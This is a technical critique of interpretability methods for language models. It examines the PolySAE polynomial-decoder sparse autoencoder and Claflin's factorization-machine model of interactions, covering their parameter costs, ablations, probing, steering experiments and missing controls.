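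A QR decomposition does not determine the sign of each column of $Q$, so software can return either one. PolySAE always chooses the sign that makes the diagonal of $R$ positive. Without this rule, a column could flip sign between steps, which would reverse its contributions to the linear and cubic parts but leave the squares unchanged.

Koromilas and colleagues write that orthonormality removes rotational ambiguity, where different versions of $U$ give the same decoder. This is partly wrong. In GPT-2 Small, columns 65 to 768 of $U$ feed only the linear part, so rotating them among themselves and rotating the matching columns of $C^{(1)}$ in the same way leaves the reconstruction unchanged. This is harmless for interpreting latents, but those columns shouldn't be interpreted individually.

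Orthonormality also limits which interactions can occur together. Suppose star and coffee should add a brand component, star and film should add a celebrity component, and no other pair should add anything. No orthonormal $U$ can do this exactly, however many columns the decoder squares. The amounts that each pair adds to the brand component form one matrix, and the amounts added to the celebrity component form another. If both matrices come from the same orthonormal columns, multiplying them must give the same result in either order. Here, one order gives a non-zero entry for coffee and film, and the other gives zero. So either an unwanted pair also gets a vector or the two desired interactions are only approximate. Without the orthonormality constraint, four squared columns would be enough.

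This is awkward for a method meant for compounds, since a word such as "star" occurs in many compounds and its meaning differs between them. How much this matters depends on how large the unwanted vectors are.

### What happens to the linear part

PolySAE also stores the decoder's ordinary directions differently from a standard autoencoder, which learns each latent's direction separately. PolySAE computes the direction $a_i$ by multiplying the matrix $C^{(1)}$ by the latent's row of $U$. This loses no expressive power when $R_1$ equals the activation's dimension, as it does in all four models that Koromilas and colleagues test, because a QR decomposition can rewrite any set of decoder directions in this form.

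The new form of the linear part in PolySAE changes training. In a standard autoencoder, the reconstruction error at a token updates only the directions of active latents. In PolySAE, every update to $C^{(1)}$ moves all the latents' directions, and so does the QR step. The quadratic and cubic parts also affect the directions because they use the same $U$. A difference between PolySAE and a standard autoencoder could therefore come from the new form of the linear part rather than from interactions. Researchers could check this by training the same decoder with $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ fixed at zero.

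When $R_1$ equals the number of dimensions, $C^{(1)}$ is a square matrix, and a trained square matrix is almost always invertible. We can then recover all the coordinates $p_r$ from the linear part $y_1$. Because $U$ is shared, the quadratic and cubic parts depend only on those same coordinates, so they are functions of $y_1$. The whole decoder is therefore equivalent to an additive decoder followed by a fixed polynomial applied to its output.

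Two codes with the same weighted sum therefore get the same reconstruction, even if they share no active latents. For the same reason, the pair vector for "star" and "coffee" depends only on their linear directions and on matrices that all latents share. Another latent with the same direction as "star" would have the same interaction with "coffee", whatever it stood for.

PolySAE therefore applies a single rule to all pairs, as composition in the strict sense requires. But its architecture forces this, so finding such a rule in a trained PolySAE is not evidence that the language model has one.

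### Size and training cost

For GPT-2 Small, a standard autoencoder has two matrices of $768 \times 16{,}384$ numbers and two sets of constants, or about 25.2 million parameters. PolySAE's $U$ is the same size as the decoder matrix it replaces. PolySAE also adds $C^{(1)}$ with 589,824 numbers, $C^{(2)}$ and $C^{(3)}$ with 49,152 each, and two scaling factors. These 688,130 extra parameters are an increase of 2.7%, which agrees with the 3% that Koromilas and colleagues report.

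About 86% of the increase comes from $C^{(1)}$, which only rewrites the linear part. The two matrices for interactions add just 0.4% to the autoencoder. The overhead is greater for models with wider activations, because $C^{(1)}$ grows with the square of the width. The same formula gives these figures for the other models, which include two sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models:

| Model | Dimensions ($R_1$) | $R_2$ and $R_3$ | Standard autoencoder | Added by PolySAE | Increase |
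|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 64 | 25.2 million | 0.69 million | 2.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 128 | 33.6 million | 1.31 million | 3.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 67.1 million | 4.72 million | 7.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 128 | 75.5 million | 5.90 million | 7.8% |

PolySAE increases training time proportionally more than it increases the parameter count. On GPT-2 Small, Koromilas and colleagues measured a training time of 108 minutes for PolySAE and 90 minutes for a standard autoencoder. PolySAE also used 10% more GPU memory. One reason for the longer training time is probably the repeated QR decomposition of a matrix with 12.6 million entries.

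### Which design choices matter

Koromilas and colleagues compared three versions of the polynomial decoder on GPT-2 Small. They measured reconstruction error and how well a single latent predicts labels such as the topic of a news article, using an F1 score with a maximum of 100.

| Decoder | Parameters | Squared error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial with full-rank projections | 37.7 million | 0.58 | 76.0 |
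| With low-rank interactions | 13.3 million | 0.53 | 75.0 |
| With low-rank interactions and orthonormal columns | 13.3 million | 0.55 | 77.9 |

Low-rank interactions cut the parameters by 65% and lowered F1 by one point. Orthonormal columns then raised F1 by 2.9 points. The paper gives 2.9 points as the final design's lead over the full-rank decoder, but that lead is 1.9 points. The table doesn't report the spread across training runs, so it is hard to know how far to rely on differences of this size.

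The first comparison also may not isolate the effect of lowering the rank, because the first version may have had a separate large matrix for each order. The parameter counts appear to cover only the decoder, and 37.7 million is exactly three matrices of $768 \times 16{,}384$. A full-rank decoder with a single shared $U$ would need only about 14.4 million.

Error rose from 0.53 to 0.55, as we would expect if orthonormality restricts the available interactions, though the increase could also be noise. Better reconstruction therefore did not cause the higher F1. Because all three versions are polynomial, the comparison does not show whether the new form of the linear part would have raised F1 on its own.

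Koromilas and colleagues also varied $R_2$ and $R_3$ while keeping $R_1$ at 768, and found that raising them above 64 did not improve reconstruction on GPT-2 Small. They conclude that the extra capacity is unnecessary and that higher-order contributions are low-dimensional.

The first conclusion is reasonable for this training method, but the second does not follow if it is about the network. PolySAE can represent any additive decoder by setting $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero, yet its error was 0.55, slightly higher than the standard TopK autoencoder's 0.52. Training evidently did not find the best decoder available. In model reduction, by contrast, *Nonlinear Model Order Reduction on Quadratic Manifolds via Greedy Algorithms* (2026) computes the linear part first and then fits the quadratic part to the remaining error. A correction fitted this way cannot increase the error on the data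 used to fit it.

If the first 64 squared coordinates do not bring the error below that of an additive decoder, finding that more coordinates do not help is weak evidence of how many dimensions the network's own interactions occupy. Researchers could estimate that number more directly by computing second differences of the activations for many pairs of concepts and measuring how many dimensions those differences span.

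## What the polynomial decoder's results show

On GPT-2 Small with TopK selection, adding products to the decoder did not lower reconstruction error. Koromilas and colleagues nevertheless argue from several other tests that the products capture composition. These tests are good evidence that PolySAE learns codes that differ from a standard autoencoder's, and that its individual latents often match human labels better. But most of the tests either omit the product terms or could give similar results if those terms were meaningless, so they are weak evidence about the products themselves.

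The first three tests below compare the two kinds of autoencoder in 12 settings, which combine four language models with three ways of selecting the active latents: TopK, BatchTopK (which keeps the largest strengths across a batch of tokens instead of at each token) and Matryoshka. In each setting, both autoencoders use the same encoder design, training data and optimiser. The last three tests use only GPT-2 Small.

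| Test | Result | The authors' inference | Control not reported in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Error higher in 7 settings, equal in 2, lower in 3 | Products do not sacrifice accuracy | The same decoder without its products |
| Predicting labels from one latent | F1 higher by 8 points on average | Latents have clearer meanings | Training with $\lambda_2 = \lambda_3 = 0$ and the same $U$ |
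| Distance between classes | Roughly 2 to 10 times larger | Classes are better separated | Latent strengths on an equal scale |
| Correlation with co-occurrence | 0.06 for interaction weights, 0.82 for covariance | Interactions reflect composition, not frequency | Random or shuffled weights |
| Scoring by a language model | 8,550 of 70,000 pairs above 0.9 | At least 8,550 added concepts | Pairs with weak interactions |
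| Steering | Better than the standard autoencoder for 21 of 27 concepts | Interactions can steer the model | Steering vectors of equal length, and the product vector itself |

### Reconstruction error

Koromilas and colleagues describe PolySAE's reconstruction error as comparable to the standard autoencoder's, which is fair. Each cell in the table below lists the standard autoencoder's figure first and PolySAE's second. Errors can't be compared between language models because the models' activations differ in scale. The last two columns are for the next test.

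| Model | Selection | Squared error | F1 with one latent | F1 with five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | TopK | 0.52 → 0.55 | 67.1 → 77.9 | 82.3 → 84.7 |
| | BatchTopK | 0.53 → 0.54 | 65.7 → 78.0 | 79.3 → 84.5 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.60 → 0.58 | 65.7 → 77.7 | 79.9 → 84.5 |
| Pythia-410M | TopK | 0.03 → 0.04 | 71.2 → 77.0 | 81.4 → 86.8 |
| | BatchTopK | 0.03 → 0.04 | 65.0 → 77.3 | 77.1 → 88.5 |
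| | Matryoshka | 0.04 → 0.04 | 64.2 → 74.6 | 74.9 → 85.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | TopK | 0.23 → 0.23 | 75.9 → 81.9 | 86.1 → 88.5 |
| | BatchTopK | 0.22 → 0.23 | 64.6 → 76.4 | 74.3 → 87.0 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.24 → 0.23 | 64.4 → 72.1 | 75.5 → 86.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | TopK | 1.59 → 1.65 | 67.7 → 68.4 | 84.6 → 77.6 |
| | BatchTopK | 1.58 → 1.68 | 64.8 → 69.4 | 77.4 → 82.2 |
| | Matryoshka | 1.69 → 1.64 | 60.9 → 65.6 | 72.1 → 75.3 |

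The two increases for Pythia-410M may be tiny, since 0.034 rounds to 0.03 and 0.036 to 0.04. For the other models, the changes range from about -4% to about +6%.

All three falls occur with Matryoshka autoencoders. Their small inner dictionaries have little room for compound latents, so products may help these autoencoders more. But three small differences are weak evidence, and the new form of PolySAE's linear part could also have caused them.

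Koromilas and colleagues also replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. On a scale where 1 means no loss, both kinds of autoencoder scored between 0.969 and 0.993, and their scores never differed by more than 0.003 in the same setting.

So the products do little harm, but these results do not show that they are useful. PolySAE could reach a comparable error even if the products contributed almost nothing, or if they only did what the linear part would have done equally well. To test whether the products are useful, researchers could keep the trained encoder's codes, remove the products and refit the linear directions. Refitting is needed because the linear part may have adapted to the products. In the Starbucks example with one squared column, part of the direction for "star" only cancelled a square term. Deleting the products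 without refitting would leave such parts in place and make the products look more important than they are.

An average over all tokens can also hide improvements on compounds. If compounds with emergent meanings make up 1% of tokens, a decoder could reconstruct them much better and barely change the average. Comparing decoders on known compounds would be more informative, especially alongside tokens where the same parts occur without forming the compound.

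### Labels predicted from one latent

The strongest results for PolySAE come from probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can predict a label from the code. Koromilas and colleagues used six datasets: short biographies labelled by profession, news articles by topic, European Parliament text by language, source code by programming language, and two sets of Amazon reviews, one labelled by sentiment and the other by product category. For each label, they picked the latent whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples. They trained a logistic regression on that latent alone and scored it by F1, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive examples it finds.

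PolySAE's F1 was 8.3 points higher on average. The gain was 11.7 points for GPT-2 Small, 9.5 for Pythia-410M, 8.5 for Pythia-1.4B and 3.3 for Gemma 2 2B. PolySAE did better in 65 of 72 comparisons, each on one dataset in one setting. An advantage this consistent is unlikely to be noise, even though the paper gives only one score per setting and no measure of variation across training runs.

The small gain for Gemma comes almost entirely from one task. PolySAE improved by an average of 16.5 points at identifying the language of European Parliament text, but by only 0.7 points on the other five datasets. With BatchTopK, its score for the sentiment of Amazon reviews fell from 71.1 to 56.4. Gemma 2 2B is the largest of the four models, so the evidence is weakest for the model most relevant to applying the method to larger ones. The models also differ in training data, architecture and the layer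 tested, so size may not explain the smaller gain.

The classifier reads one number from the code, before the decoder multiplies anything. The products can therefore affect the score only by changing which latents the autoencoder learns during training. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the interactions "absorb contextual variability" and leave each latent with a more focused meaning. This is a reasonable hypothesis, because if a product can supply what is special about Starbucks, for example, the coffee latent doesn't have to change to accommodate it.

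But the gain could also come from the new form of the linear part alone. The paper does not report training the same decoder with $\lambda_2 = \lambda_3 = 0$, which would separate the two explanations. If F1 on GPT-2 Small stayed near 78 without the products, they would not be contributing to the gain. If it fell back to about 67, the products would be responsible, though perhaps because they make training easier rather than because they represent compounds.

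Such a control is particularly important because the one-latent score can change a lot for reasons unrelated to products. On Pythia-1.4B, switching a standard autoencoder from TopK to BatchTopK lowered F1 from 75.9 to 64.6, although the decoder was additive in both cases and the reconstruction error hardly changed. This drop is larger than the average gain from PolySAE.

Part of PolySAE's lead also depends on limiting the classifier to one latent. Koromilas and colleagues report how much F1 rises when the classifier can use five, and the last column of the table adds those gains to the one-latent scores. With five latents, the average lead falls from 8.3 points to 5.5. With TopK selection it falls from 5.8 to 0.8, and on Gemma the standard autoencoder overtakes PolySAE, 84.6 to 77.6. PolySAE keeps most of its lead with BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

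PolySAE gained less from extra latents than the standard autoencoder in nine of the 12 settings, which the authors interpret as a sign that it concentrates meaning in fewer latents. This fits the result for GPT-2 Small with TopK well, where the standard autoencoder had nearly as much information about the labels but spread it over several latents, as feature splitting would. Having one latent per label is convenient for someone reading the code. But concentration doesn't explain the Gemma result, where PolySAE's five latents predicted the labels less well than the standard autoencoder's.

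PolySAE's lead in one-latent F1 also widened as the number of active latents increased. This is a little surprising if products help mainly by saving active latents, as they did in the toy case. The two results don't contradict each other, since the toy case concerned reconstruction rather than labels, but the probing result is not evidence that products save latents.

None of the labels is a compound, either. Identifying a text as Finnish or a review as positive does not require combining two concepts into one with a different meaning. A more relevant probe would distinguish mentions of Starbucks from other texts that involve both a star and coffee. It could use the product of the star and coffee latents' strengths, which anyone can also compute from a standard autoencoder's code. If that product worked better for PolySAE, its star and coffee latents would be better suited to detecting the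 compound.

### Distances between the classes

F1 depends on the classifier's boundary, so Koromilas and colleagues added a measure that doesn't use one. For each label, they used the 1-Wasserstein distance to compare the distributions of latent strengths in positive and negative examples. This distance is the smallest average change in strength needed to make one group's distribution match the other's. If a latent always has strength 2 in positive examples and 0 in negative ones, the distance is 2.

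PolySAE had the larger distance in all 72 comparisons. The PolySAE paper concludes that PolySAE's classes are "genuinely better-separated". However, the distance is proportional to the scale of the latents. If every strength in the example tripled, the distance would rise from 2 to 6, but the latent would distinguish the classes exactly as well as before.

Training does not fix the scale of a PolySAE's strengths. Multiplying them all by 3 and dividing $C^{(1)}$ by 3, $C^{(2)}$ by 9 and $C^{(3)}$ by 27 leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The shape of $U$ may also make the strengths larger. For GPT-2 Small, $U$ has 768 orthonormal columns and 16,384 rows, so the typical length of a row is about 0.22. If $C^{(1)}$ left lengths unchanged, a latent would need about 4.6 times the strength it would need with a decoder direction of length 1. $C^{(1)}$ can stretch the rows, so this need not happen,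 but the paper does not report putting the two sets of strengths on the same scale before comparing them.

The published distances suggest that scale accounts for much of the difference with TopK. A change of scale would multiply the distance by the same factor for every dataset, and the factors are close to constant:

| Model, with TopK | PolySAE's distance ÷ standard distance, across six datasets | Change in F1 across the same datasets |
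|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.9 to 2.4 | +5.7 to +18.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 3.3 to 3.5 | +0.6 to +14.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.5 to 4.9 | −1.0 to +18.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.3 to 2.6 | −7.3 to +8.2 |

On Pythia-1.4B, for instance, the distance grew about fivefold for both review sentiment and language, although F1 rose by 18.6 points for sentiment and fell by one point for language. If better separation explained the growth in distance, that growth should vary much more between tasks.

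The factors vary more with BatchTopK and Matryoshka. For Pythia-410M with BatchTopK, they range from about 4 to 15, although rounding affects the highest ones because the standard distances are so small. A single change of scale can't explain that range, so there may also be a real difference in separation. Dividing each latent's strengths by their standard deviation before measuring the distance would help isolate any such difference. PolySAE's distance increased in all seven cases where its F1 fell, so the raw distance is a poor guide to how well a latent predicts a label.

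### Interaction weights and co-occurrence

The next test is the one that the authors call critical in their abstract. If PolySAE's interactions merely recorded which latents are often active together, their size should depend on how often that happens. Koromilas and colleagues measured the strength of an interaction by the length of the pair's vector:

$$B_{ij} = \lambda_2 \, \| b_{ij} \|$$

They then ran GPT-2 Small on a million web texts and counted the tokens at which both latents were active. The correlation between $B_{ij}$ and this count was 0.06. For comparison, the covariance between pairs of latents in a standard autoencoder had a correlation of 0.82 with the count. They conclude that the polynomial terms capture compositional structure largely independently of "surface statistics".

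The two correlations aren't comparable, because $B_{ij}$ is computed from the decoder's weights and covariance is computed from the latents' activity. $B_{ij}$ can therefore be large for two latents that are never active together, while covariance is bound to be related to a count of joint activity. A fairer comparison could use weights for both autoencoders, with the cosine similarity between two decoder directions as the measure for the standard one. It could also use activity for both, by multiplying $\|b_{ij}\|$ by the average of $z_i z_j$ to find how much the interaction contributes over the whole corpus. That contribution is zero for any pair that never occurs together, so it would probably correlate more strongly with the count than $B_{ij}$ does.

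Random weights would also give a correlation near zero. Shuffling the rows of $U$ among the latents would give "star" the interactions of an unrelated latent, so the correlation with co-occurrence should be about zero. The shuffled interactions would pass this test at least as well as the trained ones.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses controls of this kind for other measures. It includes autoencoders with random weights, an autoencoder with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, and a perfect autoencoder for synthetic data whose true features are known. Similar controls here would show what correlation to expect from meaningless interactions and from correct ones. The value for correct interactions isn't obvious, because the parts of a real compound should occur together more often than chance, so correct interactions might well have some relation to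 co-occurrence.

The raw count is a poor measure of that relation because it mostly reflects how common each latent is. If the interaction weights followed the log odds ratio exactly, they would be zero for two common but unrelated latents and high for two rare but related ones, even though the common pair could have the higher count. Interactions could therefore follow statistical association closely and still have almost no correlation with the raw count.

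Koromilas and colleagues are particularly interested in pairs of latents that interact strongly but rarely occur together, and report that these often form meaningful compounds. Such pairs call for more caution than others because training includes few examples that adjust their vectors directly, yet their vectors still change during training on common pairs, which share parameters with them. A strong interaction in a rare pair may therefore be a side effect of training on common pairs. It might also be a useful generalisation from other compounds, which would be closer to composition in the strict sense. To tell, one would have to check whether the vector improves the reconstruction when the pair does occur.

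### Pairs scored by a language model

Koromilas and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to estimate how many interactions people could make sense of. The 10,000 PolySAE latents with the most total activity form about 50 million pairs. The researchers considered the interaction strength non-negligible in 292,361 of these pairs, and had GPT-4o-mini score 70,000 of those on a scale from 0 to 1. They report that 8,550 pairs, or 12%, scored above 0.9, and conclude that PolySAE adds at least 8,550 compositional concepts to its dictionary.

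The judge received the tokens that most strongly activated each latent and some sentences in which both latents were active. It had to rate how strongly each sentence matched the "composite concept implied by features i and j". The prompt contained no information about the vector that the decoder adds for the pair, so it would work equally well for any two latents in a standard autoencoder, which has no interactions.

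The score therefore measures whether sentences that activate both latents also fit both meanings. A sentence about a film star drinking coffee might score high. Because the sentences are chosen for activating both latents, any pair of interpretable latents that share a subject is likely to get some high scores.

Pairs with weak interactions would give the missing baseline if they occur together about as often as the evaluated pairs and their latents are equally easy to interpret. If 3% of those pairs scored above 0.9, we would expect about 2,100 of the 70,000 evaluated pairs to score that high regardless of interaction strength, and the other 6,450 high-scoring pairs would be a meaningful result. If the baseline was also 12%, interaction strength would not indicate whether a pair forms a compound.

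Even with that baseline, the number of high-scoring pairs could overstate the number of compound concepts, because autoencoders often have several latents with nearly the same meaning. With three latents for stars and three for coffee, a single compound could supply nine high-scoring pairs.

The paper's selected examples have a similar problem. In some, the two active latents convincingly match parts of a compound. At "Administrators", one responds to words ending in "-ers" and the other to administration, and at "genetically-modified", one responds to genetics and the other to "mod". Other examples are harder to read as compounds. At the first word of "Iron Horde", a video game faction, one latent responds to "Dragon" and "Iron" and the other to "steel" and "Pittsburgh". In "Fairfield University", a latent for "field" is paired with one for universities, but the idea of a field contributes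 little to the meaning of "Fairfield".

These pairs may not interact strongly. The examples were chosen from pairs above the 80th percentile of $B_{ij}$. A fifth of 50 million pairs is 10 million, far more than the 292,361 considered non-negligible. Unless the percentile was calculated within that smaller group, most pairs that met the condition had negligible interactions. The tables of examples list each latent's top tokens and a sentence, but not the interaction strength or anything about the vector the decoder adds.

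Koromilas and colleagues nevertheless tell general readers that PolySAE finds "genuine compositions" that go beyond "mere statistical coincidence". Their example is "financial investing", from latents for "-ing", "stock" and "market". The example text begins "Investing.com — Philippines stocks were higher after". Those latents could all be active simply because the text contains an "-ing" word and is about the stock market. To show more than that, they would have to look at what the product adds. For "star" and "coffee", this would mean checking whether $b_{ij}$ points toward what distinguishes GPT-2's activations at "Starbucks" from its activations at other mentions of coffee.

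### Steering

The final experiment changes the model's behaviour, so it could in principle show that the network uses interactions, and not just the autoencoder. For each of 27 pairs of latents from their examples, Koromilas and colleagues chose a target word, such as "Keystone" for Canada and oil, and wrote 12 prompts that the target could plausibly continue. While GPT-2 Small continued each prompt, they added a vector to its activations at layer 8 and checked how high the target ranked among its candidates for the next token.

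Across the 324 prompts, PolySAE's vectors improved the target's rank over no steering in 230 cases (71%), made it worse in three and left it unchanged in 91. Averaged over each concept's 12 prompts, the rank improved for all 27 concepts. PolySAE's vectors also produced a better average rank than the standard autoencoder's for 21 of the 27, by an average of 41.5 places. If the two methods were equally good and the concepts independent, PolySAE would do better on 21 or more concepts about 0.3% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

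The vector that they added was

$$\alpha\,(d_i + d_j)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly to steer and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the two latents' directions in the linear part of the decoder. This is a plain sum. It contains no product and no pair vector. The abstract of the conference version by Koromilas and colleagues says that "the learned interaction directions causally steer model outputs", but the experiment did not use any interaction directions. If anything, it shows that adding two directions can be enough to move GPT-2 toward a compound.

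The advantage over the standard autoencoder may still be real. Training with products might improve PolySAE's linear directions, just as it might make its latents match labels better. The PolySAE paper reports testing this by estimating a direction for each compound from data and measuring how well the steering directions align with it. Better alignment would help explain the advantage, but it would again be a result about the sum $d_i + d_j$.

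A simpler explanation is that PolySAE's vectors were longer. The paper reports neither the value of $\alpha$ nor any step that gives the two kinds of vector the same length. In many of the published examples, steering with the standard autoencoder's vector left the text unchanged, as one would expect if the vector were too short to have an effect. Researchers could rule this out by making the vectors equally long and repeating the test at several lengths.

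The pairs also favour PolySAE because they came from examples of its own interactions. A standard autoencoder may represent the same compound with a single latent. For the word "Economist", the paper's table lists a latent from the standard autoencoder whose top tokens are "economics" and "economist". Steering with that latent to produce the magazine's name would be a fairer comparison than adding two separate directions.

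The Canada and oil example shows that how well a vector appears to combine two concepts depends heavily on the target. The prompt describes a controversial cross-border pipeline project. Without steering, GPT-2 continued with the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. PolySAE's vector led to Keystone XL, and the standard vector led to the Trans Mountain pipeline. Keystone XL fits "cross-border" better, but Trans Mountain also carries Canadian oil, so the standard vector also combined the two concepts.

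Other targets have little to do with their parts. The paper lists "product" and "magazine" as targets for a pair of latents for shooting and focus, and "community" and "political" for a pair for involvement and support. For document and content, the target is "chapters", but the steered text mentions the Department of Homeland Security. The average of 41.5 places is also hard to interpret without the full set of ranks. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and a target that moves from 5,000th to 4,000th place raises the average a lot without changing what the model writes.

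*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* lists PolySAE among studies that describe representations and reconstruction without establishing how latents combine in the model's behaviour. A steering test of PolySAE's products would have to add the pair's product term as well as the two latents' directions. When both latents have strength $s$, the quadratic part of PolySAE contributes $2\lambda_2 s^2\, b_{ij}$ for the pair. Researchers could add this vector to $s(d_i + d_j)$, then repeat the test with a random vector of the same length and with another pair's vector in its place. For "star" and "coffee", the pair's own vector should make "Starbucks" more likely than the sum alone does, and the two replacements should not.

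## Interactions in the reconstruction error and in the encoder

PolySAE models interactions by multiplying latents in the decoder. Claflin, an independent researcher, instead fits interactions to the reconstruction error of an additive autoencoder. Dooms, Gauderis and their co-authors multiply in the encoder, so that each latent responds to products of the activation's dimensions. Both designs often have lower reconstruction error than the additive autoencoders they are compared with. This is weak evidence that networks combine concepts non-additively, because a linear component accounts for nearly all of Claflin's gain, and a single feature that occupies several dimensions can also leave an error that looks like an interaction.

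### A factorization machine for the leftover error

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) proposes that the same activations in a network store both which concepts are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy with "birthday" and anxiety with "diagnosis". If an additive decoder captures only which concepts are present, information about how they combine should remain in its reconstruction error. Claflin trained an autoencoder with 50,000 latents on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open language model, and then trained a second model to predict the autoencoder's error from its code.

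The second model is a neural factorization machine, which makes predictions from sparse inputs and their pairwise products. It gives each latent a vector $v_i$ of 300 learned numbers, scales the vector by the latent's strength $z_i$, and multiplies the scaled vectors of every pair position by position. An identity makes this cheap:

$$\sum_{i<j} (z_i v_i) \odot (z_j v_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Big(\sum_i z_i v_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i (z_i v_i)^2\right]$$

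The symbol $\odot$ and the squares apply to each of the 300 positions separately. Squaring the sum gives each latent's own square once and each pair's product twice, so subtracting the squares and halving the result leaves each pair's product once. With 250 active latents there are 31,125 pairs, but computing the right-hand side takes only two sums over the 250 latents. A small network then maps the 300 results to activation space.

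The formula in the paper, and in Claflin's 2025 preprint of *Feature Integration Spaces*, applies the factor of ½ only to the first term. The table compares the two versions at one position, where the scaled values of two latents are 2 and 3.

| Active latents | Identity | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Both | ½ × (25 − 13) = 6 | ½ × 25 − 13 = −0.5 |
| Only the one with value 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Only the one with value 3 | 0 | −4.5 |

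The identity gives the product, 6, and is zero when only one latent is active. The printed formula also subtracts half of each latent's square. Its second difference is still $-0.5 + 2 + 4.5 = 6$, so the interaction is unchanged, but the output now includes terms that depend on one latent alone. This may be only a misprint, but if the trained model used the printed formula, Claflin counts some of these single-latent terms as interaction.

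### How much the interactions add

The factorization machine also has a linear part, which gives each latent a vector $w_i$ and adds up these vectors in proportion to the latents' strengths. In the sequential version, the autoencoder is already trained and the machine's prediction is added to its reconstruction. If $N(z)$ is the contribution of the interactions and $b$ collects the constants, the result is

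$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + \sum_i z_i w_i + N(z) = b + \sum_i z_i (d_i + w_i) + N(z)$$

The linear part therefore only changes each latent's decoder direction from $d_i$ to $d_i + w_i$. An additive decoder could do the same.

The sequential version reduced the validation error by 23.4%, from 0.367 to 0.281. Claflin attributes 95.5% of the correction to the linear part and 4.5% to the interactions. These shares compare the average sizes of the two outputs, 0.2773 and 0.0130, so they do not measure how much error each removed. But they suggest that the correction consisted mostly of better decoder directions for the same code.

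The directions may have needed correcting because the baseline keeps only the 250 strongest latents at each token. Claflin reports an error of 0.367 for this baseline and 0.136 for the autoencoder itself. If the two errors are on the same scale, dropping latents caused most of the baseline error, and new directions could partly compensate for the missing latents.

The joint version trains the autoencoder and both parts of the factorization machine together, with reconstruction error as the only loss. Its error was 0.162, compared with 0.275 for a standard autoencoder. The reconstruction formula is the same, so the linear part is again equivalent to a change in the decoder directions. The linear part is also as large as a second decoder, with 50,000 vectors of 3,200 numbers each (the dimension of OpenLLaMA-3B), or 160 million numbers in total. This is 32.3% of the joint model's 496 million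 parameters, the share Claflin gives for the integration components.

A second decoder matrix adds no expressive power, but it can speed up training, because the sum $d_i + w_i$ can move twice as far in each step as either vector alone. The speedup could matter a lot in a run of only 5 million tokens. Training the standard autoencoder for longer, or with a higher learning rate for its decoder, would show how much of the 41% improvement comes from faster training.

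Claflin also measured how the reconstructions affect the language model's predictions. Replacing the original activations with reconstructions changes the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens, and the KL divergence measures the size of this change. Earlier work by Gurnee had found that an autoencoder's errors disturb the predictions several times more than random errors of the same size. Claflin found a ratio of about 3 for the standard autoencoder and 2.1 for the sequential version, and the linear part alone accounted for the whole improvement to within rounding. The joint version gave these improvements over the standard autoencoder:

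| Part of the factorization machine used | Reduction in KL divergence | Improvement in cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear only | 50.9% | 25.7% |
| Interactions only | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Both | 51.9% | 26.2% |

Adding the interactions to the linear part improved KL divergence by one percentage point. In the abstract, Claflin instead emphasizes a "standalone" improvement of 16.5% from the nonlinear components, with 3% of the parameters. This figure is roughly the ratio of 8.6 to 51.9, so it includes improvements that the linear part makes anyway. Claflin acknowledges this overlap and suggests that most of the computation may be "lower order".

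Joint training also produced two groups of latents, one with small weight vectors and one with larger ones. Those with small vectors contributed relatively more through the factorization machine. Claflin considers this evidence that the network itself separates concepts from their integration. However, moving part of a latent's vector from $d_i$ to $w_i$ would leave the reconstruction unchanged, so training determines the division between the two, not the network's activations. The reported correlation of −0.987 between a latent's squared length and the machine's share of its contribution is also unsurprising, since a smaller direct contribution leaves a larger share for everything else.

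### The formality and emotion experiment

Some interactions may matter to the model's behaviour even though their average contribution is small. To look for such cases, Claflin used a two-by-two design with texts that were either formal or informal and either emotional or neutral. A secondary autoencoder split the values inside the interaction part into 7,500 latents, which Claflin ranked by how much their activity varied across the four conditions. The most sensitive was latent 4022, with a p-value of $2.85 \times 10^{-9}$.

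This sensitivity is probably not due to chance, since multiplying the p-value by 7,500 to correct for the number of candidates still gives about 0.00002. But it does not establish an interaction, because a latent that simply responds to emotional text would also vary across the conditions.

Claflin then multiplied the latent's strength by −4, 0 or 4 and measured how the model's scores changed for 12 words. There were three words in each of four categories, such as "therefore" for formal and unemotional, and "totally" for casual and emotional. An analysis of variance tested whether the effect of a word's formality on the change depended on its emotionality. The result was significant at every setting:

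| Latent's strength multiplied by | p-value of the interaction | Reported size of the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.0273 | 0.0007 |
| 0 | 0.0257 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.0397 | 0.0004 |

The interaction remains when the latent is off. If the changes are measured relative to a run with the latent at its natural strength, this could be because multiplying by 0 is also an intervention. The three settings would then be 5, 1 and 3 units away from the natural multiplier of 1, which fits the reported sizes well, given that the sizes are rounded to one digit. The three p-values would be similar because they come from the same pattern at different scales, so they would not count as three separate confirmations. If the baseline was the original model without reconstruction, an interaction at zero could come from the reconstruction error and have nothing to do with latent 4022.

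The effect is also tiny. If the effect sizes are in the units of the model's scores, the largest would change the odds of a word by less than 0.1%. A p-value of 0.027 is modest evidence when a researcher has tested several latents and settings. The result for one latent, chosen from 7,500 for its sensitivity, also provides little evidence about the others.

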